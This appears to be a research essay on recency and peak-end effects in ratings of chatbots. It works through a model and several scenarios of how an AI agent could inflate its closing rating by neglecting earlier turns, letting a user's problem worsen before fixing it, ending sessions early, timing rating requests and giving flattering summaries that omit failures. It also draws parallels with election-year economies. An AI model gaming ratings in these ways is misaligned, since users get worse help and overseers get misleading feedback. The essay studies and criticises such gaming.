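Few studies of dialogue systems collect both momentary ratings and a closing rating. Smith, Hsu and colleagues collected both in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), which compared ways to evaluate chatbots. Crowdworkers chatted with one of three versions of Facebook's BlenderBot or with a related model trained only on Reddit posts. Each side spoke six times. After every reply from the chatbot, the worker marked whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on similar questions.

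Smith and colleagues then used the marks for the six replies to predict the closing rating. Marks for later replies generally had larger coefficients, which the researchers read as a possible *recency bias*, meaning that workers may have remembered the latest turns more strongly. This is the most direct evidence that people weight the end of a chatbot conversation more heavily, but each evaluation had only 68 closing ratings on average. The researchers also didn't vary the order of good and bad replies, so later replies may have differed from earlier ones in more than position.

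Early and late replies certainly differed in content. Every conversation began with the worker typing "Hi!", and the first exchanges were mostly greetings and pleasantries, which reveal little about a chatbot's quality. Workers may also have marked a late reply partly on how well it fitted what came before. If a chatbot contradicts itself in its sixth reply, that is a fault in the whole conversation, and it makes sense for it to affect the closing rating. Because the workers had marked each reply as they went along, their closing ratings may also have followed those marks more closely than they otherwise would have.

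The two kinds of rating sometimes ranked the chatbots differently. Workers found 39 per cent of the Reddit model's replies interesting, compared with 35 per cent for a BlenderBot version free to give short answers. In the closing ratings for interestingness, the Reddit model scored 3.30 and that BlenderBot version 3.76. The four-point gap in the momentary ratings is small, but the reversal has a plausible explanation. The Reddit model had no training on dialogue, so its replies made less sense in context. A reply can be interesting on its own even when the conversation is incoherent. Closing ratings can reflect faults of this kind, so a difference between them and the momentary ratings isn't always a failure of memory.

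In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) ran a better test of timing, because they controlled when the chatbot failed. They asked 257 people in the United Kingdom to complete three tasks with a fictitious bank's chatbot. Some had everyday tasks, such as scheduling automatic payments, and others had tasks with more at stake, such as reporting an unknown transaction. The chatbot failed in the first, second or third task, or in none. When it failed, it misunderstood the request, asked the person to rephrase it and finally said that it couldn't help. The same task always failed, whatever its position, so the content of the failure stayed the same.

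After each task, people rated how pleasant they felt on a scale from 1 to 9. At the end, they rated their overall trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7. The table shows each group's average across the three pleasantness ratings, calculated from the published group means, next to its overall trust rating.

| When the chatbot failed | Everyday tasks: average pleasantness | Everyday tasks: overall trust | Higher-stakes tasks: average pleasantness | Higher-stakes tasks: overall trust |
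|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.3 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| First task | 6.1 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Second task | 6.1 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Third task | 6.2 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

In the everyday tasks, the three groups that experienced a failure felt about equally good on average, but their overall trust was steadily lower the later the failure came. Later failures didn't feel significantly worse than earlier ones. In the higher-stakes tasks, pleasantness was lower after a failure in the third task than after an earlier failure (3.75, compared with about 4.6), but Følstad and colleagues found that this difference could also be chance. The timing of the failure seems to have affected the final judgement much more than it affected how people felt.

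People also recovered quickly. When the chatbot failed in the first everyday task, pleasantness dropped to 4.9, then rose to 6.8 after the next task succeeded. Trust in the chatbot's help with the particular task rose from about 1 to nearly 6. *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots* (Law, Følstad and van As, 2022), which reported an earlier experiment with 251 people, likewise found that damaged trust didn't carry over to the next task. But in the later experiment, people who met a failure at the start still finished with less overall trust than people who met none.

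These results support the idea that people give recent events more weight, but they don't clearly support the peak-end rule. If the failure counts as the peak, the first and second groups had almost the same peak and good ending. Their peak-end scores for the everyday tasks are about 5.8 and 5.6, and the third group's is 4.7. The rule therefore predicts little difference between the first two groups and a large drop for the third, but overall trust fell by 0.5 between the first and second groups and by only 0.2 between the second and third. A weight that grows gradually towards the end would fit better. However, people's answers varied widely within each group, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

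Overall trust also isn't quite a closing rating of the conversation, because one of the questions was whether people felt they could depend on the chatbot when they needed customer service, which concerns the future. Every group that met a failure had seen two successes and one failure, so trust based only on counting them would be the same in each group. But a person might reasonably treat the latest result as the best guide to how the chatbot works now, and so trust it less after a recent failure than after an earlier one followed by successes. This chatbot also chose from prepared answers, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people react when a language model makes a subtle mistake or explains one away.

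### The evidence for language models

Studies of more capable systems rarely vary where good and bad replies fall in a conversation, but Huang, Lin and colleagues varied conversation length in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024). They built two chatbots on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. One answered a question immediately, while the other first asked up to three, five or seven questions of its own. Twenty-four participants used both and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after each answer.

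For open-ended questions, such as whether any bad situation can be turned into a good one, average satisfaction was 3.64 with an immediate answer and 3.44, 3.57 and 4.33 after three, five and seven questions. For practical questions, such as where to watch a television series, the average was 4.36 with an immediate answer and between 4.13 and 4.20 in the longer chats. Only the increase from 3.64 to 4.33 was statistically significant (p = 0.041), and it could easily be due to chance, because it was based on 12 long conversations and was one of several comparisons.

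Even a solid increase wouldn't contradict duration neglect. Seven questions give the model more information about what the user wants, so the longer chat may also produce a better answer. Separating the effect of length from that of a better answer would require momentary ratings, which Huang and colleagues didn't collect during the chats. Their participants did describe a drawback of length that a sum of pleasant moments would miss. Several preferred the direct chatbot when they needed an answer quickly.

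The problem of outcomes also arises with coding assistants. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared versions of a software agent that differed either in the underlying language model or in how the agent worked. Changing the model changed user satisfaction by about 6 per cent in one test and 8 per cent in another, while having the agent plan its work first changed it by only 3 per cent. The researchers took this to mean that users care more about the finished work than about how the agent gets there. The inference is loose, because a different model changes how the agent works as well as what it produces. If it is right, a high rating at the end of a coding session may mostly reflect whether the code works, and users may be right to pay little attention to the tedious middle.

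Much of the recent work on satisfaction doesn't use ratings from users. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a language model read the conversations and assigned satisfaction scores from 1 to 5. Human reviewers agreed with it in over 87 per cent of cases, but they were also judging from the text, using clues such as complaints about errors and expressions of thanks. These scores can't measure how users remember a conversation.

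Thanks are a particularly doubtful clue to satisfaction, because they tend to come at the end. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) presents a method for estimating satisfaction from signs in the dialogue. In one of its examples, the assistant reports that the user's chosen dates are unavailable and offers to check others. The user declines and says thank you. The method lists the thanks as its main reason for predicting satisfaction. The user may indeed have been satisfied, but many people say thank you to end a conversation that hasn't helped them. An estimator that relies on polite closing remarks could give extra weight to the last turn even if users don't. The researchers also caution that estimates made for whole sessions may not suit individual utterances.

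*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does include users' own judgements. Ninety people rated 6,474 separate replies in Chinese-language conversations about planning meals, gifts, travel and learning. The researchers tested how well automatic judges could predict these ratings. The correlation with users' ratings was only about 0.13 to 0.21 for language models working from general instructions, and 0.36 for a judge that also had a summary of the user's earlier ratings. These weak correlations are a reason to distrust studies in which a model stands in for the user.

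Wang and colleagues also suggest that a few key turns may dominate a user's final experience, which is close to the idea behind the peak-end rule. But their main analysis predicts ratings of single turns, and their ratings of whole sessions come from a separate dataset, so the main analysis can't show whether the key turns are the best, the worst or the last.

There is very little direct evidence that people follow the peak-end rule when they rate current AI systems. The bank chatbot experiment shows that the timing of a failure can change a final judgement, but it measured trust in an older kind of system. The BlenderBot study found that later turns counted more in short conversations with weak models, but it didn't test whether the peak or the average could explain the ratings instead. Findings about film clips and colonoscopies make it reasonable to expect something similar with language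 models, but they can't show how much weight people would give to each part of a conversation.

The bank experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could have people ask a current language model several unrelated questions, with one poor answer placed at random. One group would rate each answer as it came and then the whole conversation. A second group would give only the final rating, to check whether rating each answer had changed it. Some conversations would need one outstanding answer instead of a poor one, so that the peak varied separately from the end. Researchers could also ask some users how good the conversation was on average and others whether it had helped them, to see how much of any extra weight on the ending comes from the question asked.

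## How an agent can raise its closing rating without serving the person better

An agent with limited effort to put into a conversation can put most of it into the parts the user will remember afterward. A simple mathematical model shows how strong the incentive to do this can be. Suppose the agent has 100 units of effort to divide among ten turns, where effort might mean longer reasoning, more searches or more careful checking. Suppose also that the quality of a turn, meaning how good it feels to the user, is the square root of the effort put into it. A turn with 4 units of effort then has a quality of 2, and a quality of 4 takes 16 units, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

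### Ten turns and 100 units of effort

To get the highest total quality, the agent should use the same number of units on every turn, because moving a unit from a turn with more to a turn with less raises the total. Ten units a turn gives each turn a quality of √10, about 3.16, for a total of 31.6 over ten turns. The average, best and last turns are all worth 3.16, so the closing rating is 3.16 however the user weighs them.

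Now suppose that the rating is half the average turn and half the peak-end score:

R = ½ · average + ½ · (peak + end)/2

The agent does best to make the last turn the best one, so that it counts as both peak and end. (With the peak in an earlier turn, the rating can't exceed 4.47.) The last turn then has a weight of 0.05 from the average, 0.25 as the peak and 0.25 as the end, which makes 0.55. Each of the other nine turns has a weight of 0.05. If e₁ to e₁₀ are the amounts of effort,

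R = 0.05 · (√e₁ + … + √e₉) + 0.55 · √e₁₀

The rating is highest when an extra unit of effort would add the same amount to it on every turn. Otherwise, the agent could raise the rating by moving effort to a turn where it would add more. On a turn with weight a and effort e, an extra unit adds about a/(2√e), so √e must be proportional to a, and e to a². The squared weights are 0.0025 for each of the first nine turns and 0.3025 for the last, and they sum to 0.325. The last turn therefore gets 0.3025/0.325 of the effort, about 93 units, and each of the others gets about 0.77. The last turn has a quality of 9.65, and the others have 0.88 each. The rating rises from 3.16 to 5.70, while total quality falls from 31.6 to 17.5.

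These weights are only an example. The table shows the best plan for other mixtures, from a rater who uses only the peak and the end to one who uses only the average.

| Weight on the average | Effort on the last turn | Closing rating | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 99 | 7.79 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 5.70 | 17.5 |
| 0.75 | 68 | 3.95 | 25.3 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 3.30 | 30.3 |
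| 1 | 10 | 3.16 | 31.6 |

Multiplying the rating by the total gives 100 in every row, apart from rounding. This follows from the square root and from weights that add up to one, so any gain in the agent's rating comes with a proportionate loss of total quality. The loss shrinks quickly as the average gains weight. When the average has a weight of 0.9, the loss is only about 4 per cent, although a third of the effort still goes into the last turn.

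The incentive to save effort for the end doesn't depend on the peak-end rule. It also arises when a rater simply forgets, so that each turn counts for a fifth less than the one after it. With the weights scaled to add up to one, the plan that maximizes the rating puts 36 units into the last turn, 23 into the one before, and less than one into the first. The rating is 3.71 and total quality is 26.9. In *Optimal Structure of Experiential Services*, Roels (2019) solves a more general version of this problem for businesses such as concert halls and spas. When forgetting is the only psychological effect, the best design is also a crescendo. Roels distrusts the pure peak-end rule as a guide to design because it would give a fixed set of activities the same score in any order with the same ending.

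Roels also assumes that customers stay until the end, which is reasonable for a massage but less so for a chat. A user who gets nine replies worth 0.88 each will probably leave before the tenth. If users quit whenever a turn falls below 2, the agent must spend 4 units on each of the first nine turns and has 64 left for the last. The threat of leaving thus protects users a good deal, since total quality recovers to 26, while the agent's rating falls only to 5.30.

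The agent also has to know which turn will be the last. In most chats the user decides when to stop, so an agent that can't predict this has to make every turn good enough to be the last. It can avoid this problem if it can end the conversation itself or choose when the user gives the rating.

### Six strategies

The model covers only how an agent divides its effort, but an agent can also change what happens in a conversation, when it ends and how the user remembers it. An AI system needn't plan any of this, because training on closing ratings favours whatever raises them. Most of the strategies below would work on a rater who merely forgets parts of the conversation, and only one owes much of its effect to the peak.

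The simplest way is to save effort for the end, as in the model. A woman asks an AI system for help with a grant application. Early on she asks whether her charity qualifies, and the system replies, "That depends on the funder's rules," although it could have looked them up. Eight messages later she asks for a summary of the project and gets a superb one. This can raise the closing rating just because people forget earlier messages, and the peak-end rule makes the rating-maximizing plan distribute effort even more unevenly. An automatic rater can have the same weakness by design. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) includes a prompt for estimating a customer's satisfaction with an entire service session, with instructions for the language model to weigh how the customer feels by the end.

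An agent can raise its rating with less effort by adding a pleasant close. Suppose a tenant gets four decent replies about a broken boiler and then a useless one, and types, "I'll just ring the landlord again." The agent answers, "You've been so patient with all this. I hope you're warm by tonight!" If the five replies felt like 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2, and the farewell like 5, the peak-end score rises from 4 to 5.5. The average falls from 5.2 to 5.17, so the farewell would not raise the rating if the tenant weighed every turn equally, but it would if they had half forgotten the earlier ones.

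Scripted farewells are older than current language models. *Tartan* (2018) describes a chatbot, built for Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, that asked whether the user wanted to stop and then exchanged pleasantries before ending the conversation. This is ordinary politeness, and nothing suggests that its designers meant to inflate ratings.

Studies of teaching show that a small pleasure can raise ratings of unrelated things. The Daily Northwestern's *Chocolates sweeten up student assessments* (2007) reported that when the psychologists Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee handed out chocolate on the day students evaluated a course, the evaluations improved. A conference abstract, *Does Distributing Chocolate in Class Boost Instructor Course Ratings?* (2018), criticized that study for considerable shortcomings and noted that nobody had replicated it.

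Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018) provide better evidence in *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*. They randomly assigned 118 medical students to 20 groups and gave half the groups free chocolate cookies during a session on emergency medicine. All the groups had the same teachers and material. The groups with cookies gave the teachers 113.4 points on average, against 109.2 from the others, and rated even the course material higher, at 10.1 against 8.4. With only ten groups per condition, one or two cheerful groups could account for part of the difference. The cookies were also available during the session, not just at its end, so the trial shows that mood affects ratings but doesn't show that endings have special weight.

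A more harmful strategy is to let a problem grow and then solve it. Suppose an assistant notices at the second turn that a user's spreadsheet counts one column twice, but says nothing until her budget is thousands of pounds out and she is close to panic. Then it writes, "Found it! Column F was in there twice." A rater who forgets earlier turns gives the delayed fix more weight because it is recent. But letting the problem get worse raises the rating further only if the rating depends on how intense the relief is, either because the relief becomes the peak of the interaction or because it feels better after the misery before it.

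Li, Dai and Qi (2021) model that contrast in *A Theory of Interior Peaks*. They assume that customers judge each activity against what they have just got used to and remember the best activity longer than the rest. When the best activity belongs in the middle, the provider should schedule a low point immediately before or after it. If the provider can choose the activities, it may do best to include only the most and least enjoyable ones.

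In real conversations this could easily backfire, because if the panic is more intense than the relief, the panic is the peak. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen warns designers in *The Peak–End Rule* that confetti on the last screen won't outweigh an infuriating failure in the middle. But research on customer complaints suggests the tactic could sometimes work. The *service recovery paradox* is the finding that customers are sometimes more satisfied after a failure and a good recovery than they would have been with no failure. In *Service Recovery Paradox*, de Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007) combined the mixed results of earlier studies and found that the paradox held on average for satisfaction, but not for customers' intention to buy again or for what they told other people. A rating might therefore go up without any gain in loyalty.

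Role-play experiments with business students suggest that the paradox is most likely when the failure is mild, is the first one, and seems largely outside the company's control, so an agent that let the trouble grow would have to hide that it had done so. In the bank chatbot experiment, even an early failure followed by two successes lowered final trust.

Stopping at a high point takes less deceit. A man practising Spanish finally gets a difficult verb form right, and his AI tutor says, "Perfect! Let's finish there for today," although he had another half hour and wanted to use it. Suppose the session's three turns felt like 5, 6 and 9, and three more would each have felt like 6. Stopping gives a peak-end score of 9 and an average of 6.7. Continuing would have lowered these to 7.5 and 6.3, but raised the total from 20 to 38. The early stop therefore raises the rating from someone who averages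 the moments as well as from someone who follows the peak-end rule. It works if the rater neglects duration, and fails if the rater adds up the moments.

An agent that can't end the conversation may still be able to choose when the user rates it. For example, a coding agent could ask for a rating as soon as the program runs, before the user has tried it on real data. Nielsen counts asking at the emotional high point among the abuses of the peak-end rule, because it inflates the scores and hides real problems from the organisation. He considers it fine to ask at a natural point of completion. Asking at the high point raises the rating from a user who forgets earlier events, since the high point is also the most recent one. It can also raise the rating from a user with a perfect memory, if the problems appear after the rating.

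The way an agent asks for criticism can also affect its rating. In Fox (2006), *The availability heuristic in the classroom*, university students had to list either two or ten ways to improve a course before rating it, and those asked for ten rated it more favourably. Thinking of ten criticisms is hard, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that there isn't much to criticise. An agent could exploit this by asking for many criticisms before the rating, which would also make it appear unusually open to complaints.

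The last strategy is a flattering summary. After a long search for suppliers, an assistant closes with, "We compared twelve suppliers, cut your costs and built a plan you can rely on." It leaves out that three of the twelve had gone out of business, and that the user was the one who found this out. The summary works because she has forgotten some of what happened, or can't be bothered to scroll back, and takes the assistant's account as the record. This doesn't depend on the peak-end rule. An honest summary could lower the rating by reminding her of the dead ends along with the useful results.

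### Advice from service design

Businesses have had advice of this kind for decades. In *Want to Perfect Your Company's Service?*, Chase and Dasu (2001) used the psychology of memory to develop five principles for managers, starting with "finish strong". They argue that a company is better off with a fairly weak start and a modest improvement at the end than with a brilliant start and a so-so finish. Their evidence is mostly anecdotal. In one example, a consulting firm exceeded its goals in a year-long project but got low marks, apparently because the results showed no upswing at the end. In another, a mother who had travelled with a baby still spoke fondly, nine years later, of the airline staff who helped with her luggage after the flight.

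Some of the advice does the customer no harm. Help at the baggage belt is useful wherever it comes in the journey. Other advice is harder to defend, such as Chase and Dasu's suggestion that a consultant might start with a client's distribution centre and leave the call centre for later because the call centre is likely to yield the larger savings. If the consultant could do either first, the client goes without the larger savings for months so that the project can end well. This is very close to the effort model, with the client's money in place of the quality of each turn.

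They also discuss a six-year-old whose dental hygienist accidentally hurts him when she has two teeth left to clean. They argue that she should carry on because the milder discomfort at the end will leave him with a better memory. This resembles the longer colonoscopy, except that the two teeth need cleaning anyway, so stopping would only move that discomfort to the next visit.

Their second principle is to get bad experiences out of the way early and to deliver bad news promptly. This mostly serves both the agent and the client, since a client who learns of a problem in the first week can do something about it. In *Designing the Soft Side of Customer Service*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Dasu and Chase later added that people then have something to look forward to. People feel that anticipation during the episode, so this benefit doesn't depend on memory.

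*The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay* (Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels, 2016), a paper in operations management, works out when a strong ending is best. It assumes that customers forget and that they acclimate, meaning that they judge each activity against a reference level that follows what they have recently received. To maximize remembered satisfaction with a short experience, the provider should arrange activities in order of increasing quality and give most of the time to the best ones. In a long experience, quality should start fairly high, sink and then rise steeply. The provider should spend most of the time on the worst activities so that the rise at the end is as steep as possible.

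Acclimation and forgetting have different moral weight, though both can favour a strong ending. Forgetting changes only the verdict. Acclimation changes how each moment feels. In the extreme case where people compare every activity x only with the one before it, and nobody forgets anything, total experienced utility is

(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (x_T − x_{T−1}) = x_T − x₀

where x₀ is what the customer was used to at the start. Everything in between cancels, so a better ending really does give the customer a better experience. Real people acclimate only partly, and some things, such as correct tax advice, are worth having whether or not they feel like an improvement. But a rising sequence isn't proof of gaming.

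Putting the best part of an interaction first can be a better design than saving it for the end. *The Engineering of Consumer Experiences under Affect Assimilation and Quality Contrast* considers customers whose enjoyment of one activity carries over to the next, so starting with the best activity may improve everything after it. An excellent first answer could likewise improve a conversation by saving the user several confused follow-up questions.

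### An agent built around peaks and endings

One research team has already built the peak-end rule into an AI agent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Alignment in Time*, describe APEMO, a control layer that decides where a language model should spend its computation during a long task. It leaves the model itself unchanged. After each turn it looks for signs of trouble, such as repetition or drifting away from the subject, and directs extra work to low points and to the ending. Its measure of quality for a task with T turns is

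Q = w_p · (best turn) + w_e · (average of the last two turns)

where w_p and w_e are the weights on the peak and the end. The full objective adds a term for how likely a user would be to use the system again, and subtracts terms for frustration and computing cost. Repairing a bad turn in the middle usually leaves Q as it was, because Q contains only the *best* turn and the last two. The reason to repair it must come mainly from the other terms.

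Shi and DiFranzo tested APEMO on small models with roughly one to two billion parameters. In 20 runs of eight turns, it raised average quality by 14.5 per cent over a simpler peak-end policy and used 6.3 per cent more computing. Against a policy that responded only to signs of frustration, the gain was 43 per cent, with 8.2 per cent more computing. In another test, they deliberately degraded the model's reasoning partway through. APEMO's final output was about 30 per cent better than that of the peak-end policy, with 5.3 per cent more computing, but it was less clear that APEMO recovered faster in the turns just after the fault. In two-turn conversations, which have no middle turns to neglect, the gain in average quality was smaller, at 8.5 per cent.

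Average quality rose in these tests, although the effort model predicts a fall. The two results are compatible because the model assumes that every turn responds to effort in the same way, so moving effort away from an equal split can only reduce the total. But extra work on a turn that has gone badly wrong may achieve more than it would elsewhere, and repairing that turn raises the average as well as the ending. Some of the gain may also come from extra computation, since the policies all had the same budget but did not use the same amount of it.

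No people rated these conversations. The "reuse probability" that APEMO improved is a calculated score, and Shi and DiFranzo say that trust and willingness to return still need testing with human participants. They treat the uneven weight of moments under the peak-end rule as a predictable feature of evaluation that a system can use, "rather than bias to be corrected". This approach is harmless and probably helpful when a system repairs its worst turns. But the same objective would also reward a system for neglecting turns three to six if the designers gave little weight to frustration and users didn't leave.

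### Where good service ends and gaming begins

An agent games a rating when it raises the rating without improving the person's experience or the judgement they would make if fully informed. These changes can only be measured against something else the agent could have done, so whether a behaviour counts as gaming can depend on the alternative chosen for comparison.

A kind farewell makes the user feel slightly better than an abrupt one, so it is a real improvement even if it raises the rating by more than it deserves. In *When Language Matters*, Packard, Li and Berger (2023) studied customer service calls at two firms and ran four experiments with 1,589 people. Customers were more satisfied when employees used warm language at the start and end and more analytical language in the middle. "My pleasure. Take care now" is a warm ending, while "I'm glad we could solve that for you" emphasizes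 competence. In 185 calls to an online retailer, they controlled for whether the employee had solved the problem, so the benefit of warmth wasn't simply a sign that the call had gone well.

In the boiler example, the farewell is gaming if it takes the place of help. If the system could have found the number of an emergency repair service but wrote a charming goodbye instead, the tenant is worse off, and would say so on seeing what the system could have done. The customer-care prompt in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* partly allows for this because it includes a separate score for the outcome, which is low when a warm agent leaves the matter unresolved.

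Teachers face a similar choice when they decide where to put the hard part of a lesson. Suppose a teacher covers a difficult proof first and ends with easy applications, and the students leave in a good mood. If they learn more because they were fresh for the proof, they would still approve of the order after seeing their exam results. If they learn less because the applications would have prepared them for the proof, the teacher has gained a better rating by teaching them less. If the order changes neither how much they learn nor their total enjoyment of the lesson, choosing it to raise the rating is still gaming by the definition. It harms no student, but it could harm a colleague whose equally good lessons end with the proof.

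Sincere repair of a mistake is the hardest case to judge from outside. Suppose an assistant deletes the wrong file, says so at once, restores it and sets up a backup. That is plainly better service than leaving the file deleted, and the user would agree if they knew all the facts. Chase and Dasu note that an apology is the right response to rudeness, but that after a botched job the provider must fix the problem and compensate the customer, and an apology can't replace either. An assistant that apologises well but leaves the file deleted is relying on its manner to raise its rating.

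But an assistant that had noticed the risk to the file ten minutes earlier, and waited, could produce the same apology, restored file and backup. The conversation and the rating would be the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the user would need a record of what the assistant knew and when, which the chat transcript doesn't contain.

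## Observed cases in elections and chatbots

American voters give their president something close to a rating at the end of each term, and they base it largely on the election-year economy. In *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, Lenz (2014) points out that this leaves much to luck, since chance mostly decides whether a given year falls in an upswing or a downswing. Jimmy Carter's short, severe recession came in 1980, the year he stood for re-election. Lenz suggests that Ronald Reagan might never have become president if it had come a year earlier or later.

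To see what such voters can miss, suppose two presidents each take over an economy in which the average person earns 100 a year.

| President | Growth in years 1 to 4 | Total growth | Extra income over the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4%, 4%, 3%, 1% | 12.5% | 36 |
| B | 1%, 1%, 2%, 4% | 8.2% | 15 |

The last column adds up how far income was above 100 in each of the four years. It comes closest to experienced utility, because growth in the first year also raises income in the next three, while growth in the last year raises only that year's income. President A does better on both measures. But a voter who looks at the election year prefers B, and so does a voter who averages the best year and the last (2.5 for A, 4 for B). Voters who wanted to reward what they experienced would give early growth more weight than late growth. The figures use income as a stand-in for feeling, though, and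 people who quickly get used to a higher income may mostly notice the latest rise.

### Voters who mean to judge the whole term

Voters seem to favour the election year unintentionally. For *Substituting the End for the Whole*, Healy and Lenz (2014) ran more than two dozen surveys and experiments on how people judge a president's economic record. When asked directly, people said they gave all four years roughly equal weight, with a little extra for the recent ones.

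Political scientists had two standard explanations for the gap between this intention and how people vote. Voters might forget the earlier years, or they might think the election year is the best guide to a president's ability. Healy and Lenz showed people graphs of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term and asked them to rate the economy under that president. Nobody had to remember the earlier years, because the graphs showed them, but people still gave the last year extra weight. They stopped doing this when the researchers also showed them total growth over the term.

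The disappearance suggests that voters don't use the last year deliberately, since someone who thought it was the best evidence of ability would have no reason to drop it after learning the total. Healy and Lenz conclude that people want the total, can't easily find it, and use the final year instead without noticing. Kahneman described the same kind of substitution in people who answer a question about a sum with an average. The final year is an easy substitute because the news mostly covers recent changes in jobs and incomes and seldom gives growth over a whole term.

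Participants may have inferred from the printed total which number the researchers cared about, though people in the surveys had already said they wanted that number. A bigger limitation is that participants rated an anonymous president from a graph, with no party loyalties involved. Lenz recommends that governments and newspapers report growth over the whole term, but the experiments can't show how many votes that would change.

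The graphs also suggest that letting users look back over a conversation before rating it may not stop them from judging it by the last few replies. People in the experiments had the full record in front of them and still overweighted the end until someone added it up for them.

In a 2012 paper, Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Lenz studied the same bias with experimental games. Participants received payments from an "allocator" over many rounds, then chose whether to keep or replace it. The researchers told them to count every round equally and gave them a financial incentive to do so. Participants who learned only after round 12 that they would face this choice gave more weight to the most recent payments than those who knew from the start.

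People told in advance could presumably keep a rough tally as the payments came in, while those told late had to rely on memory. Most chatbot users are like the second group, because they learn that they will be asked for a rating only when the request appears.

Two other experiments in the series resemble strategies that an agent could use. A lottery unrelated to the allocator affected whether people kept the allocator, much as free cookies improved medical students' opinion of their teachers. Rhetoric that directed attention to recent performance led people to weigh it more heavily, and a flattering summary at the end of a chat might do the same.

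### Late payments in Honduras

A field experiment in Honduras offers evidence from a real election. A government programme paid poor families up to 10,000 lempiras (about $500) a year if they sent a child to school or took young children to health check-ups. *Voter Response to Peak and End Transfers* (Galiani, Hajj and colleagues, 2016) compared 816 villages that had been randomly assigned to three groups.

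All the villages were supposed to receive regular payments of similar size, but the programme ran behind schedule. In one group of 150 villages, families received large catch-up payments shortly before a household survey in March 2013. A second group of 150 received its large payments after the survey, starting in June. The remaining 516 villages received their payments more evenly. The presidential election was in November.

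The incumbent party's share of the vote was 2.4 percentage points higher in the first group than in the villages with even payments, and 1.9 points higher in the second. Turnout was also higher, by 2.5 and 2.3 points. The second group is the more informative comparison because its villages had received about as much money per registered voter as those with even payments, but differed in the size of their biggest and last payments. The researchers estimated that raising the average of those two payments by 100 lempiras per voter added half a percentage point to the incumbent's vote share, while the total amount paid had almost no effect.

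This looks like the peak-end rule with money in place of feelings, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the peak from that of the end, because the last payment was often also the largest and some families had received only one. A vote is also a choice about the future, unlike a rating of a colonoscopy, and Galiani and colleagues add that voters may have behaved this way because they reasoned that a large recent payment was the best sign of what the party would do for them next.

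Families may also have been better off with one large payment than with several small ones. In a Kenyan experiment that Galiani and colleagues cite, households that received aid as a lump sum ended up owning more than households that received it in instalments. If a single payment bought a Honduran family a cow that smaller ones would not have, the family's gratitude isn't evidence of faulty memory.

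Nothing suggests that politicians timed these payments to win votes. The agency seems to have rushed out the first group's money so that families would have the promised amount before the survey. But a party that gains from large, late payments has little reason to pay on time.

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Economic voting behavior*, looked for the same pattern in 595 elections in 70 countries between 1960 and 2020. For each term, they averaged economic growth in the best year and the election year. When this average was one percentage point higher, the incumbent's vote share was about 1.5 points higher, even after controlling for the economy's performance over the whole term. The best year mattered more than the election year, which counts against the view that voters judge the whole term only by its end.

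These estimates need more caution than the Honduran ones. A term contains only a few annual growth figures, so the best year, the last year and the average overlap heavily. To better estimate cause and effect, Shen and colleagues used changes in growth that came from world oil prices and American interest rates. This works only if oil prices affect votes through growth alone, but they also affect what voters pay for fuel. The "peak" is also always the best year, so a severe recession in the middle of a term doesn't count as one.

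### What governments do before elections

In 1975, the economist William Nordhaus modelled how a government seeking votes would behave if voters had short memories. The government can push unemployment down for a while, but inflation rises afterwards. Voters dislike both unemployment and inflation, and judge the government mainly on recent years. It therefore wins the most votes by accepting high unemployment just after an election, which brings inflation down, and then reducing unemployment as the next election approaches. Much of the resulting inflation arrives after that election.

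Like the agent that saved its effort for the last turn, this government produces good results just before it is judged. It also delays the harm until after the vote, which would work even on voters who remembered the whole term perfectly. In *Study looks for reason, solutions for voters' short-term view of economic returns* (2014), a University of California, Berkeley press release, Healy and Lenz give the example of Richard Nixon, who won re-election in a landslide with policies that many people later blamed for high inflation. They warn that short-sighted voters are likely to elect the best manipulators of the economy instead of the best leaders. Elections could therefore reward this conduct even if no politician knew of Nordhaus's work.

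Recent European data show government spending rising before elections. Afonso, Alves and Leal (2026), in *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*, analysed quarterly data for EU countries from 2000 to 2024. Elections were consistently associated with higher primary expenditure, meaning all government spending except interest on debt. Spending rose on public-sector pay, purchases and investment, with investment starting to rise before the election year. Government revenue didn't change significantly.

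Afonso and colleagues found the increases only around regular elections, not early ones. A government that knows the date years ahead can save popular projects for it, but one facing a sudden election can't, just as a chatbot can't plan for the end of a conversation if it can't predict when the user will leave. The difference may also arise because governments often call early elections when they are in trouble, and a government that has lost its majority may be unable to pass a generous budget.

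Taxes also seem to change around elections. In *National elections and sub-national electoral cycles*, López-Villavicencio and Oriola (2025) found that regional public spending in the European Union rose around national elections between 1995 and 2022, and that some taxes fell. According to Afonso and colleagues' summary, strict fiscal rules weakened the pattern in spending but may have encouraged governments to cut taxes instead. They also cite research on 22 countries in which governments tended to postpone tax increases until after an election, the reverse of Chase and Dasu's advice that businesses deliver bad news early.

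Spending more before an election isn't always rating gaming. A new road is useful whichever year it opens, and an approaching election may push a government to do things it should have done anyway. The spending is gaming if the government could have opened the road two years earlier but held it back, or if the bill comes later and voters would have refused it. Budget totals don't show which case applies. Some governments may also fail to win votes this way, since other research cited by Afonso and colleagues finds that voters tend to punish large deficits.

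### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

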